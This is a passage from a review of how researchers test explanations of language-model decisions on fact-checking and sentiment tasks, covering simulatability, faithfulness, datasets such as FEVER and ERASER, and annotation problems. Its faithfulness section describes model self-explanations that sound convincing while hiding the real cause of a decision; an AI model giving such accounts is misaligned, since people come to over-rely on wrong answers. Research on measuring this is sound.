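# Fact-checking and sentiment classification as test tasks for explanations of language-model decisions

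## What a study of explanations measures, and the two tasks

Language models are computer programs trained on large amounts of text. They are commonly used for classification, which means assigning a passage one label from a short list. Two such tasks are fact-checking, in which the model labels a claim true or false, and sentiment classification, in which it labels an opinion, typically a film or product review, positive or negative.

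The model computes the label from millions or billions of numbers, and looking at those numbers gives a person almost no idea why it chose one label over the other. An explanation is anything shown to a reader that accounts for the decision, such as a few highlighted words or a reason in ordinary sentences. Many methods produce explanations, and the obvious way to find out whether one of them helps is to test it with people. But an explanation might help readers predict what the model will do, help them do the task better, or just make them feel better informed, and a study that measures one of these has not measured the others.

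Two invented examples illustrate the difference. The review is "The plot is thin and the jokes are tired, but I laughed all the way home", and a sentiment model labels it positive. The claim is "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics", and a fact-checking model labels it false. The model is right, because the Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie* lists two prizes, one in physics in 1903 and one in chemistry in 1911.

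### Three answers and three outcomes

Each item has a correct answer, a model's answer and a reader's answer. For the claim, the correct answer comes from the prize records. For the review, it comes from the reviewer's own rating or from a label that other people agreed on. Positive is the sensible label here, since the review's last clause outweighs the complaints. The reader's answer depends on what the researcher asked. A person can reasonably give different answers to "What will the model say about this claim?" and "Is this claim true?"

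For item $i$, write $y_i$ for the correct answer, $m_i$ for the model's answer, $p_i$ for the reader's prediction of the model and $d_i$ for the reader's own decision. Over $n$ items,

$$\text{simulatability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[p_i = m_i], \qquad \text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[d_i = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The correct answer $y_i$ appears nowhere in simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, put this into their original description of the test: a person must reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output". The remaining outcome is the subjective rating, a number the reader gives for how clear, trustworthy or helpful the explanation seemed. Neither $y_i$ nor $m_i$ enters into that at all.

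Suppose the model had wrongly called the Curie claim true. A reader who understands the model well would predict "true" but give "false" as her own answer, earning full marks on both measures. A reader who answered "true" both times would have predicted the model correctly but misjudged the claim. Accepting a model's wrong answer is called over-reliance.

When the model is right, the two measures can't differ in this way, because the correct answer is also the correct prediction of the model. A reader who has no insight into the model but always gives the correct answer therefore gets a simulatability score equal to the model's accuracy. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people on a movie-review classifier that was right about 81% of the time, so such a reader would have scored about 81% on an ordinary sample of reviews. Balancing the model's right and wrong decisions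 was one of several controls Hase and Bansal used against this.

Simulation tests come in two forms. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's label for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader first sees an input, the model's label for it and perhaps an explanation, and then predicts the model's label for an edited version. For instance, the reader might learn that the model labels the review positive, and then predict its label for "The plot is thin and the jokes are tired, but I smiled all the way home".

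An experiment about food shows most clearly how much the three outcomes can differ. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals together with a simulated AI, correct 75% of the time, that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Some explanations showed four similar plates, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. One group of participants had to predict the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, but they trusted the AI with similar plates slightly more, and 62% preferred it.

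A separate group made their own judgments about the meals with the AI's help, and there the preference reversed, with 63% preferring the AI that gave ingredient lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, people shown ingredient lists got the answer right only 48% of the time, against 63% for people shown similar plates. Measuring only predictions would have suggested a tie, and measuring only the preferences of people making decisions would have favored the explanation that left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes. The experiment shows that different measures can favor different explanations within a single task, but the AI was scripted and the inputs were photographs, so the sizes of these gaps shouldn't be carried over to claims or reviews.

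Studies with text point the same way, though less strongly. Hase and Bansal asked readers to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" On the movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in the reader's accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range includes both zero and a modest benefit, so the study did not establish that ratings indicate usefulness. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict how GPT-4 would answer yes/no questions. When participants could read GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

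### Kinds of explanation

A highlight explanation marks the input words that a method scores as most important to the decision. One widely used method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the text, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a positive or negative weight. Hase and Bansal's classifier labelled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks".

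A written rationale is a reason in ordinary sentences, usually one that a language model generates. When a model writes about its own decision, researchers often call the result a self-explanation. In older work, "rationale" can instead mean a highlight, which is a snippet of the input. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of test data for explanation methods, uses the word this way.

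For the two running items, the two forms might look like this, with the highlighted words in bold:

| Item | Highlight explanation | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Review, labelled positive | The plot is thin and the jokes are tired, **but** I **laughed** all the way home | The reviewer finds fault with the plot and the jokes but had a good time, so the overall opinion is favourable. |
| Claim, labelled false | Claim: Marie Curie won **two** Nobel Prizes in **physics**. Evidence: The Nobel Prize in **Chemistry** 1911 | Curie won two Nobel Prizes, but only the 1903 prize was in physics. The 1911 prize was in chemistry. |

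The highlight on the claim leaves more work for the reader, who has to connect "physics" in one text with "Chemistry" in the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes highlights that supply the connection by marking pairs of words or pairs of longer phrases. In Sun's example, a claim about the Rodney King riots, the top single words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", and it is hard to recover any argument from them. A phrase-pair highlight would join "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County", which is a step in checking the claim.

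In the claim-checking studies, a contrastive explanation gives the case for both answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT argue separately that a claim was true and that it was false, then put the two arguments side by side. For the Curie claim, the case for "true" would have to rely on the 1903 physics prize and the fact that there were two prizes, and leave out what the second one was for. Some of the arguments are quite bad. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by citing proposals for future missions as proof of further visits and treating a count of 14 moons as a contradiction.

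A counterfactual explanation is a small edit to the input that changes the model's answer. Replacing "laughed" with "yawned" might turn the review negative, and replacing "two Nobel Prizes" with "a Nobel Prize" should turn the claim true. Counterfactual simulation also uses an edited text, but there the edit is the test question. Edits that a program finds can be strange, such as "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which Hase and Bansal showed to readers. Language models can also write counterfactual edits to explain their own decisions, and a researcher can check these by running the edited text through the model to see whether the label changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the share of edits that pass this check rises by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

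The last common kind is the similar example, which shows the reader another case that the model treats as close to this one. For the "funny moment or two" review, Hase and Bansal's system returned a review of *Murders by Numbers* that calls it not a great movie but "a perfectly acceptable widget". A similar example for the Curie claim could be "Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes in chemistry", which is false for a similar reason, since Pauling's second prize was the Peace Prize.

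### Faithful and plausible

The written rationales in the table sound right, but they may not describe what the model did. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces a person. The model might have labelled the review positive only because "laughed" appeared mostly in favourable reviews in its training data, without using the contrast marked by "but". In that case, the rationale about weighing faults against enjoyment would be plausible but unfaithful.

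Neither property requires the model to be right. If the model had called the Curie claim false because it had wrongly stored that Curie won only one prize, the label would be correct, but a faithful explanation would have to report the mistake. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, worry most about convincing explanations that hide the real cause of a decision, because people often find a model's self-explanations persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

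Nobody can observe the true reasoning and compare, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. For highlights, DeYoung and colleagues delete the marked words and measure how much confidence the model loses in its original answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

where $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its chosen label $j$ for the full text $x$, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words $r$. If the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the whole review and 0.35 once "but" and "laughed" were gone, the score would be 0.55, and the highlight would have caught something that mattered. A companion test, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether they support the same answer.

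This method's results are harder to interpret for large models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that such models may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed. This could mean that the highlight was unfaithful or that the model reacts unpredictably to text with missing words, and the deletion test alone can't show which.

Deletion doesn't work for written rationales because they aren't part of the input. Sun describes a substitute test, which inserts a word that changes the model's answer and checks whether the new rationale mentions it. If adding "alone" to the end of the review turned the label negative, but the rationale still cited the thin plot and didn't mention the added word, that would count against the rationale. Sun reports that critics of such tests argue they show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another,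 not whether the answer and the rationale came from the same internal process.

These tests are probably too imperfect to support a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and later results fit that view. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models standing in for human readers predicted another model's behaviour 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately when they had its self-explanations. The explanations therefore carried information about the model, even if they fell well short of a full account. This result doesn't show whether human readers could extract the same information.

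### Checking a claim from memory, with a document, or with search

A sentiment model receives the whole review, but a fact-checking model may receive only the claim, and its performance depends heavily on what else it is given. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) separate three settings in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. In the closed-book setting, the model gets no outside text and must rely on what it learned in training. In the source-given setting, it gets the page or passage that settles the claim. In the search-like setting, it gets extracts from up to ten candidate pages and must determine which to rely on.

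Niwa and colleagues tested models on the same Japanese claims in all three settings. They scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance over the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Random guessing scores about 0.31. Given only the claim, GPT-5.1 scored 0.549 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.600. They scored 0.770 and 0.753 with the deciding passage, and 0.700 and 0.705 with the candidate pages. For these two models, nearly all of the drop between passage and pages came from having to read a full page instead of a short passage. The scores of four smaller open models fell further when they had to choose among pages.

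Niwa and colleagues had collected the pages beforehand. Real search is harder than this because a live system can also fail to find the evidence. Si and colleagues retrieved ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each of their claims, and for 81.5% of the claims those paragraphs contained every sentence needed for a verdict. Adding the paragraphs still raised the accuracy of ChatGPT's verdicts from 59.5% to 78.0%, on a set where half the claims were true.

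What an explanation can contain also depends on whether the model is given evidence. If the model checks the Curie claim from memory, a highlight can mark only words in the claim, and the reader has to take the rationale's sentence about the 1911 chemistry prize on trust. If the model has the prize record, the highlight can mark "Chemistry" in the record, and the rationale can cite the record.

The reader may not have the same evidence as the model. In one condition of the study by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote its explanation from the ten paragraphs and participants saw only the explanation; in another, they also saw the paragraphs. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), participants could open the underlying evidence whenever they wanted. They kept using it to check the AI's verdict, though less often when they also had a written rationale. A reader who can open the prize record can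 settle the Curie claim without any explanation, so a correct answer doesn't show that the explanation helped her.

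## Why researchers choose these two tasks

Researchers could test explanations on almost any decision a model makes, and some have used predictions of loan defaults, house prices and medical risks. Researchers often choose fact-checking and sentiment classification largely because such studies are cheap to run. Low cost is a reasonable basis for the choice, but every advantage people cite for the two tasks has a drawback.

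### Two answers

When a task has only two answers, a computer can score it, and nobody has to judge whether a free-form response was good enough. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, which researchers can use as a baseline for every result.

That floor is of little use unless the two labels are about equally common. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims written from Wikipedia. Its training set has 80,035 supported claims and 29,775 refuted ones, so labeling all of these claims true would be right 73% of the time. The development and test sets avoid this problem by having equal numbers of each label.

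When a task has only two answers, an explanation can also easily reveal the model's answer, which researchers call label leakage. For example, a reader who sees the explanation "The reviewer had a good time" can predict "positive" without learning anything about the model.

### Readers without training

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose sentiment classification for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* partly because it takes little expertise and so suits crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. In pilot tests, unassisted workers labelled 87% of beer reviews and 85% of Amazon book reviews correctly. A review took about 17 seconds, while the logic questions in the same study, taken from the American law school admission test, took about a minute each. About 84% of recruits passed the screening and data checks for the reviews. Only 35% passed the screening for the logic questions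 and finished the task, although that screening was stricter.

This reason supports the choice of fact-checking less well. Anyone can read "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics", but deciding whether it is true requires knowledge or evidence. Thorne and colleagues trained all their annotators and advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. When five annotators labelled the same claims, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

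*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) describes an online game in which players had to spot the false claim in a pair. About 80% of their votes were correct, but players could spend points to see evidence, so this figure doesn't measure what people know unaided.

Critics can fairly say that researchers picked sentiment classification because it was convenient. The best defense is that participants are cheap enough for large studies, which are useful because small ones can easily miss an effect of a few percentage points. Bansal and colleagues, for example, tested 1,626 people across their three tasks. But more participants don't create headroom, the gap between how well readers do without an explanation and the best possible score. If people already label 87% of beer reviews correctly, a perfect explanation can add at most 13 points.

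Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) note in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* that researchers studying highlight explanations often try sentiment classification first, because they would expect a highlight to mark strong words such as "fantastic" and "terrible". Sentiment is a reasonable first check but a weak test, because a program that looked up emotional words in a dictionary would produce convincing highlights without consulting the model.

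### Public data with marked evidence

Both tasks have large public datasets, and in some of them people have marked the evidence for each label. ERASER, a collection by DeYoung and colleagues, puts seven datasets with marked evidence into one format, including a set of movie reviews and a subset of FEVER.

| | Movie reviews | FEVER claims |
|---|---|---|
| Items for training / development / test | 1,600 / 200 / 200 | 97,957 / 6,122 / 6,111 |
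| Average length of the text | 774 words and punctuation marks | 327 words and punctuation marks |
| Unit of marked evidence | Phrase | Sentence |
| Agreement between markers (Cohen's kappa) | 0.71, on 96 reviews | 0.85, on 24 documents |

The FEVER length refers to the Wikipedia text, since the claims average about nine words. The subset leaves out any claim whose evidence spans more than one document, such as the Rodney King claim, which needs one page for the location of the riots and another for the size of the county.

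Only some of the evidence in the reviews was originally marked, so DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to mark all of it in each of the 200 test reviews, which took about five minutes per review. For FEVER, the original annotators had recorded the sentences that justified their verdicts. Thorne and colleagues compared a sample of these with the work of expert annotators who could search all of Wikipedia without a time limit. About 95% of the sentences that the original annotators had marked were good evidence, but they had found only 72% of the evidence that the experts found. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings.

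Members of the research team marked the 24 FEVER documents, while paid workers marked the reviews. The FEVER annotators also chose sentences, which leaves less room for disagreement than choosing where a phrase begins and ends, as the review annotators did. The higher agreement on FEVER therefore doesn't show that evidence is clearer for claims than for reviews.

Researchers use these markings to score explanations automatically, by counting how often a method picks the same words as people did. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, point out that the ERASER documentation doesn't report which instructions annotators received. They had workers mark important words in 100 short, clear-cut movie-review sentences under several sets of instructions. Workers who saw examples with long phrases marked longer stretches than workers who saw examples with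 single words. Workers made the shortest markings when told to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident of the label. Some explanation methods also scored better against the markings from particular instructions, so a method's score depends partly on how the annotators were instructed.

### A practical use for claim checking

Many people need help checking claims, but few need help deciding whether a review they have just read is favorable. Thorne and colleagues say they built FEVER because of the growing demand for verification.

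The FEVER claims don't look much like the claims people want checked. Annotators took facts from Wikipedia sentences and altered them, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. Eisenschlos and colleagues list odd results such as "Tipper Gore was created in 1048" and "Toy Story is incapable of being a film". They also show that phrases such as "is only", "did not" and "incapable of" tend to indicate that a FEVER claim is false. A model could rely on this wording and ignore the evidence. A faithful explanation of its verdict would then have to cite the wording, which wouldn't help someone who wants to know whether the claim is true.

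They built their own dataset, FoolMeTwice, to try to fix this. Players wrote claims based on Wikipedia pages to fool other players, and earned more points when an opponent needed a lot of time and evidence to get the right answer. The dataset has 12,968 claims, of which 49.4% are true. Si and colleagues used claims from it in their study with ChatGPT.

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. Their dataset, DRUID, pairs each claim with up to five pieces of evidence, most of which they found through Google and Bing. This setup is much closer to real use, but one of the pieces is the fact-checker's own summary, so a model may copy the verdict from it instead of inferring it from the other evidence.

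### How the middle disappears

Opinions don't naturally come in two kinds, and neither do claims. Researchers get two answers by removing whatever falls between them.

In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) from 10,662 movie-review excerpts. Half were already labeled positive and half negative, based on each writer's overall opinion of the film. People then rated the sentences on a slider without seeing the rest of the review, and many sentences turned out to be arguably neutral.

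Dataset builders had been leaving out reviews with middling ratings for years before that. Skeptric's *Thumbs Up?*, a blogger's reconstruction of an early movie-review study, says the researchers kept only the highest- and lowest-rated reviews. The documentation for the IMDb review dataset on Hugging Face describes a similar selection.

| Dataset | Size | What happens to the middle |
|---|---|---|
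| SST | 11,855 sentences | The two-way version drops neutral sentences, about 20% of the total |
| IMDb | 50,000 labelled reviews | Negative means 4 or less out of 10 and positive means 7 or more, with nothing in between |
| Beer and Amazon reviews | 50 of each in the study by Bansal and colleagues | The researchers reduced the labels to two and picked unambiguous reviews |
| FEVER | 185,445 claims | About 26% have the label "not enough info", and ERASER deletes them |
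| FoolMeTwice | 12,968 claims | The rules forbid claims that lack enough information |
| DRUID | 5,490 pairs of claim and evidence | The middle stays, with four grades of "insufficient" between "supports" and "refutes" |

DRUID gives an idea of how much the other claim datasets leave out. About half of the evidence its search found either had no clear stance on the claim or wasn't enough to settle it.

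The missing label, "not enough info", also covers cases where careful people hesitate to call a claim true or false. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", FEVER's annotators could find a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, but Thorne and colleagues told them to choose "not enough info" because a person can hold two citizenships. If the only choices were "true" and "false", most people would presumably choose "false", and the data would not show their doubt.

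Removing the middle label also merges uncertainty from conflicting evidence with uncertainty from missing evidence. Suppose a model reads two sources that contradict each other about a claim and gives "true" a probability of 0.45, "false" 0.45 and "not enough information" 0.10. For another claim, it finds nothing relevant and gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. If we delete "not enough information" and rescale the other two probabilities to add up to 1, both cases become 0.5 and 0.5.

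Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, measure uncertainty by entropy,

$$u(X) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid X)\,\log P(y \mid X),$$

where $X$ is the claim with its evidence and $y$ runs over the possible labels. With three labels and natural logarithms, the contradictory case has an entropy of 0.95 and the empty case 0.39, because in the empty case the model is fairly sure that the evidence settles nothing. With two labels, both come out at 0.69.

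A fact-checker would weigh two sources against each other if they conflicted, but would look for more evidence if there were too little. She can't tell which case she is facing from a bare verdict or a statement like "I am 73% confident". Sun and colleagues therefore keep a neutral label and generate explanations that identify the conflicting passages.

Bansal and colleagues reasonably cut ambiguous reviews, because nobody can compute the accuracy of a decision when the correct answer is unclear. This problem doesn't affect simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict the model's output, because the model will label even a lukewarm review positive or negative. A simulatability study could keep those reviews, and probably should, since a reader most needs an explanation to predict the model's label on them.

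### Rare mistakes and familiar items

Researchers can observe over-reliance only when the model is wrong, and strong models are rarely wrong on easy items. The best model that Socher and colleagues tested in 2013 correctly classified 85.4% of SST sentences as positive or negative, and later models have scored well above that. If a current model were right about 96% of reviews, a study with 50 ordinary reviews would contain about two mistakes, too few to show how explanations affect people when the model is wrong.

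A researcher who wants natural mistakes will find more of them among claims than among reviews. In the 2026 tests by Niwa and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 stayed below a macro-F1 of 0.8 even when given the passage that settles the claim, and did much worse from memory. Those scores cover three labels, so dropping "not enough information" might raise them, and newer models may do better.

Researchers usually choose the items to control how often the model is wrong. Bansal and colleagues picked reviews so that their model was right 84% of the time, which put eight mistakes among the 50 reviews. In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (2021), González, Bansal and colleagues chose questions that a question-answering model got right exactly half the time, so that people couldn't do well just by trusting it. They also removed questions where the model was right but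 the explanation failed to justify the answer, which probably made the explanations look better than they would in practice.

Researchers can get enough mistakes to study by choosing which items participants see. But participants then see the model fail far more often than it would in normal use, which may make them more suspicious of it than ordinary users would be.

Models may also have seen the test items from public datasets during training. These datasets have been online for years, and DeYoung and colleagues released even ERASER's test sets, partly because they thought it was still unsettled how explanations should be scored. In the IMDb data, no film appears in both the training and the test reviews. This prevents a model from exploiting film titles it saw in training, but it doesn't help if the test reviews themselves were in the model's training data.

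If a model recalls a review's label from its training data, an explanation that credits the word "laughed" is wrong about how the model got its answer. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing new items or editing old ones, as they already do in counterfactual simulation. Bansal and colleagues checked that their law school questions weren't easy to find online and weren't in the model's training data, and the same check would make sense for reviews. Recall matters less in studies of how people use a model's advice, because the advice can be good or bad whether or not the model recalled it.

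### Predicting the model as a stand-in

The objection with the most direct experimental support is that asking readers to predict an AI's answer is a proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues argue that this task stands in for the decisions people want help with, and that its results may not carry over to those decisions.

They tested this with the meal photographs described earlier. Both experiments used the same 24 plates and the same kinds of explanation from a scripted AI that was wrong on six of them. In the first, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. The 18 who had no AI were right 46% of the time, the 19 who saw only its recommendations were right 68% of the time, and the 65 who saw recommendations with explanations were right 74% of the time. The explanations helped somewhat, though the AI alone would have scored 75%.

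The two groups preferred opposite kinds of explanation, and Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. A person who has to predict the AI must study the explanation, whereas a person making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up in which eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud fits this account. Thinking aloud presumably made them pay closer attention, and eight preferred similar plates, as the prediction group had. The researchers also repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

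This is good evidence that preferences from a prediction study don't transfer. The evidence about performance is more mixed, because overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either experiment. Accuracy differed only on the plates the AI got wrong.

Participants in the prediction task could see the true fat content, so they would have matched the AI about 75% of the time by just repeating the correct answer. They averaged 64%. This design, rather than prediction itself, may explain some of the mismatch between the experiments.

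How much the objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who wants to know where a sentiment model will fail has to predict the model's behavior, so prediction is her real task. Someone deciding whether to believe a claim needs the right answer, so a study should measure whether she gets it. A study in which people label reviews with a model's help is harder to classify. Hardly anyone does this outside an experiment, so the labeling decision is itself a stand-in for a real one.

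## Where the evidence lies in a review and in a claim

A review usually contains the evidence for its label, because the label records the writer's opinion of the film and the writer states that opinion in the text, often several times. A claim seldom contains the evidence for its label, because its truth depends on facts outside the text. For example, "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics" is false because one of her prizes was for chemistry, but the sentence would read the same if it were true.

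A reader who learns only that the model marked "laughed" in the running review can guess the label and see why a model might choose it, because people who laugh at a comedy have usually enjoyed it. If she learns only that the model marked "physics" in the claim, she knows which detail mattered but not whether it counted for or against the claim. A model could just as well mark "physics" in "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics", which is true. The mark makes sense once she also sees the words "The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1911", because the two fields conflict.

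The reader of the review also has to weigh words against each other, since "thin" and "tired" count against the film and "laughed" counts for it. But she can still reach the right answer when a word is missing, as the review is positive even without "tired". The prize record, however, no longer refutes the claim once "Chemistry" is removed. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022) gives a real case in which one modifier of a number was removed from a piece of evidence. Human annotators judged the remaining evidence too weak to support the claim, but two models still treated it as sufficient.

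### Reading one sentence at a time

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, tested how well a model can predict a label from a single sentence. They split each document into sentences and had BERT, a language model from 2018, make a separate prediction from each one. The input was the claim plus one sentence of the Wikipedia text for FEVER, and one sentence of the review for movie reviews. The model's most confident prediction became its final answer, and the sentence used for that prediction served as the explanation.

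The model had to learn which sentences deserved confidence. If $c_i$ is its highest score for any label on sentence $i$, and $l_i$ is the error of its prediction from that sentence, training minimized

$$\sum_i w_i\, l_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread over the sentences. The weights add up to 1, so the model couldn't ignore every sentence. It did best by being confident where its prediction was right. In a second version, Glockner and colleagues also trained the model on which sentences people had marked as evidence.

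| What the model used | FEVER accuracy | Movie-review accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| One sentence, trained on labels only | 90.1% | 60.6% |
| One sentence, also trained on marked evidence | 90.7% | 85.8% |
| Up to two sentences, trained on labels only | 90.6% | Not tested |
| Up to two sentences, also trained on marked evidence | 91.1% | Not tested |

I think most reviews contain a sentence that gives away the verdict, though their evidence may be more scattered than the evidence for a claim, which tends to sit in one sentence. A model that had learned from human markings could label reviews from one sentence with 85.8% accuracy. Guessing would score about 50% on either dataset. The model trained on labels alone mostly failed to find the telling sentence in a review.

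Glockner and colleagues trace this failure to the way reviewers write. One negative review praises two actors, their characters' friendship and a subplot in four consecutive sentences before saying "the film ultimately fails". During training, the model must learn either to label such praise negative or to rely on it less, and either makes the model worse at recognizing positive reviews. On the development set, it recognized 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones. A FEVER document, by contrast, normally contains evidence for or against the claim but not both.

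Some of the gap has more ordinary causes. The model was trained on far fewer reviews than claims, and its accuracy on reviews varied a lot between runs. Poor sentence splitting also caused errors. In a favorable review of the political satire *Primary Colors*, the model picked the fragment "so really it's scary" and classified the review as negative. The fragment had been split from the first part of its sentence, which called the film a provocative documentation of something.

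The FEVER result partly reflects how Thorne and colleagues built the dataset from altered Wikipedia sentences. In the ERASER version, 96,702 of the 97,957 training claims have evidence that fits in one sentence. A political claim about unemployment under two governments would presumably need more than one. When trained on labels only, the model labelled 90.1% of claims correctly, but it both gave the right label and chose a fully adequate marked sentence for only 72.2%. In some of the other cases it may have found good evidence that the annotators had missed, and in others it may have relied on the claim's wording.

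All of these accuracies are out of date, since current models read whole documents and are far stronger than BERT. But reviews mix praise and complaint regardless of the model, and a reader who sees only a highlighted phrase still has to cope with that.

### Repetition and dependence

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, examined the human markings themselves. They removed marked words at random, a few more each time, and measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the remaining marked words for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

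When marked words repeat one another, removing a few hardly weakens the rest, and adding a few back to the unmarked text is enough to restore the model's answer. Movie reviews and the SST sentences showed this pattern. Two tasks that ask about the relation between texts showed a different one, in which the marked words depend on one another, so removing a few ruins the set and adding a few back doesn't help.

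FEVER fits the contrast less well. Both scores fell fast, which under Carton and colleagues' scheme indicates short markings whose individual words are informative. Their discussion instead interprets the pattern as irrelevance, which doesn't match the scheme. They suggest that FEVER's markings show less dependence because each is one continuous stretch of text. They also warn that six datasets, with different instructions for annotators, are too few to attribute such differences to the type of task.

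One of their FEVER examples does show dependence clearly. The claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The annotator marked the date in a sentence beginning "It was released on July 1, 1997" but not the album's title in the sentence before. This marking scored 0.005 on a scale where 1 means that the marked words fully support the model's answer, because the marked words don't identify what "it" was.

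*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) reports that crowdworkers who saw only the marked parts of movie reviews labelled the reviews with 99% accuracy. Accuracy was 87% on reading-comprehension questions, where the reader also has to relate the marked passage to a question.

In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT model to choose evidence sentences and predict the label together. When they deleted the chosen sentences from a review, the prediction stayed the same 92.2% of the time. This doesn't mean the chosen sentences were a bad explanation, because reviews are repetitive and the remaining sentences may express the same opinion.

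On FEVER, the prediction also stayed the same 85.1% of the time after the evidence was deleted, which is surprising if the model needed that evidence. Part of the reason may be that some documents state the relevant fact more than once. But the model also labeled 75.7% of claims correctly without a document, compared with 89.4% with one, so it probably didn't use the evidence for many claims.

Atanasova and colleagues also argue that human markings mean something different in fact-checking than in reviews. Markings in a review record which phrases one person found persuasive, and another person could reasonably choose others. In fact-checking, the markings show where the information needed for the verdict is. On this view, overlap with them measures whether a system found that information, not just whether its explanation looks sensible to people. I find this convincing for a system that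 checks claims against documents. But if a system gets three quarters of its answers from the claim alone, finding the right sentence doesn't show that it used it.

### What the claim gives away

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER claims without the evidence and got 61.7% accuracy on the three labels, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The wording of a claim can hint at its label. For example, 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were labelled "refuted".

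The model could have been using facts it learned in earlier training. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained a different model twice, once with word representations learned from large amounts of text and once with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1% with the random representations, so most of the advantage came from the phrasing of FEVER claims, not from knowledge about the world.

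They then wrote new claims and evidence so that each claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, which meant the claim's wording alone could not show which label was correct. BERT's accuracy on supported and refuted claims dropped from 86.2% on the ordinary development set to 58.3% on the new pairs.

In other datasets, the wording of a claim reveals much less about its label. On *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset that adds tables as evidence, a model that sees only the claim scores 58%, while always choosing the most common label scores 56%. On *AmbiFC* (2021), which collects ambiguous claims, the figures are 71.7% and 68.6%. So the wording problem comes mainly from how people wrote the FEVER claims. Two collections of real claims, Liar and MultiFC, also contain clues, which *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) attributes to political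 viewpoints.

### When models mark their own evidence

Researchers can ask newer models which words mattered. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares the words models chose with words people had marked. The revised version covers Gemma3, Llama3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, all open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

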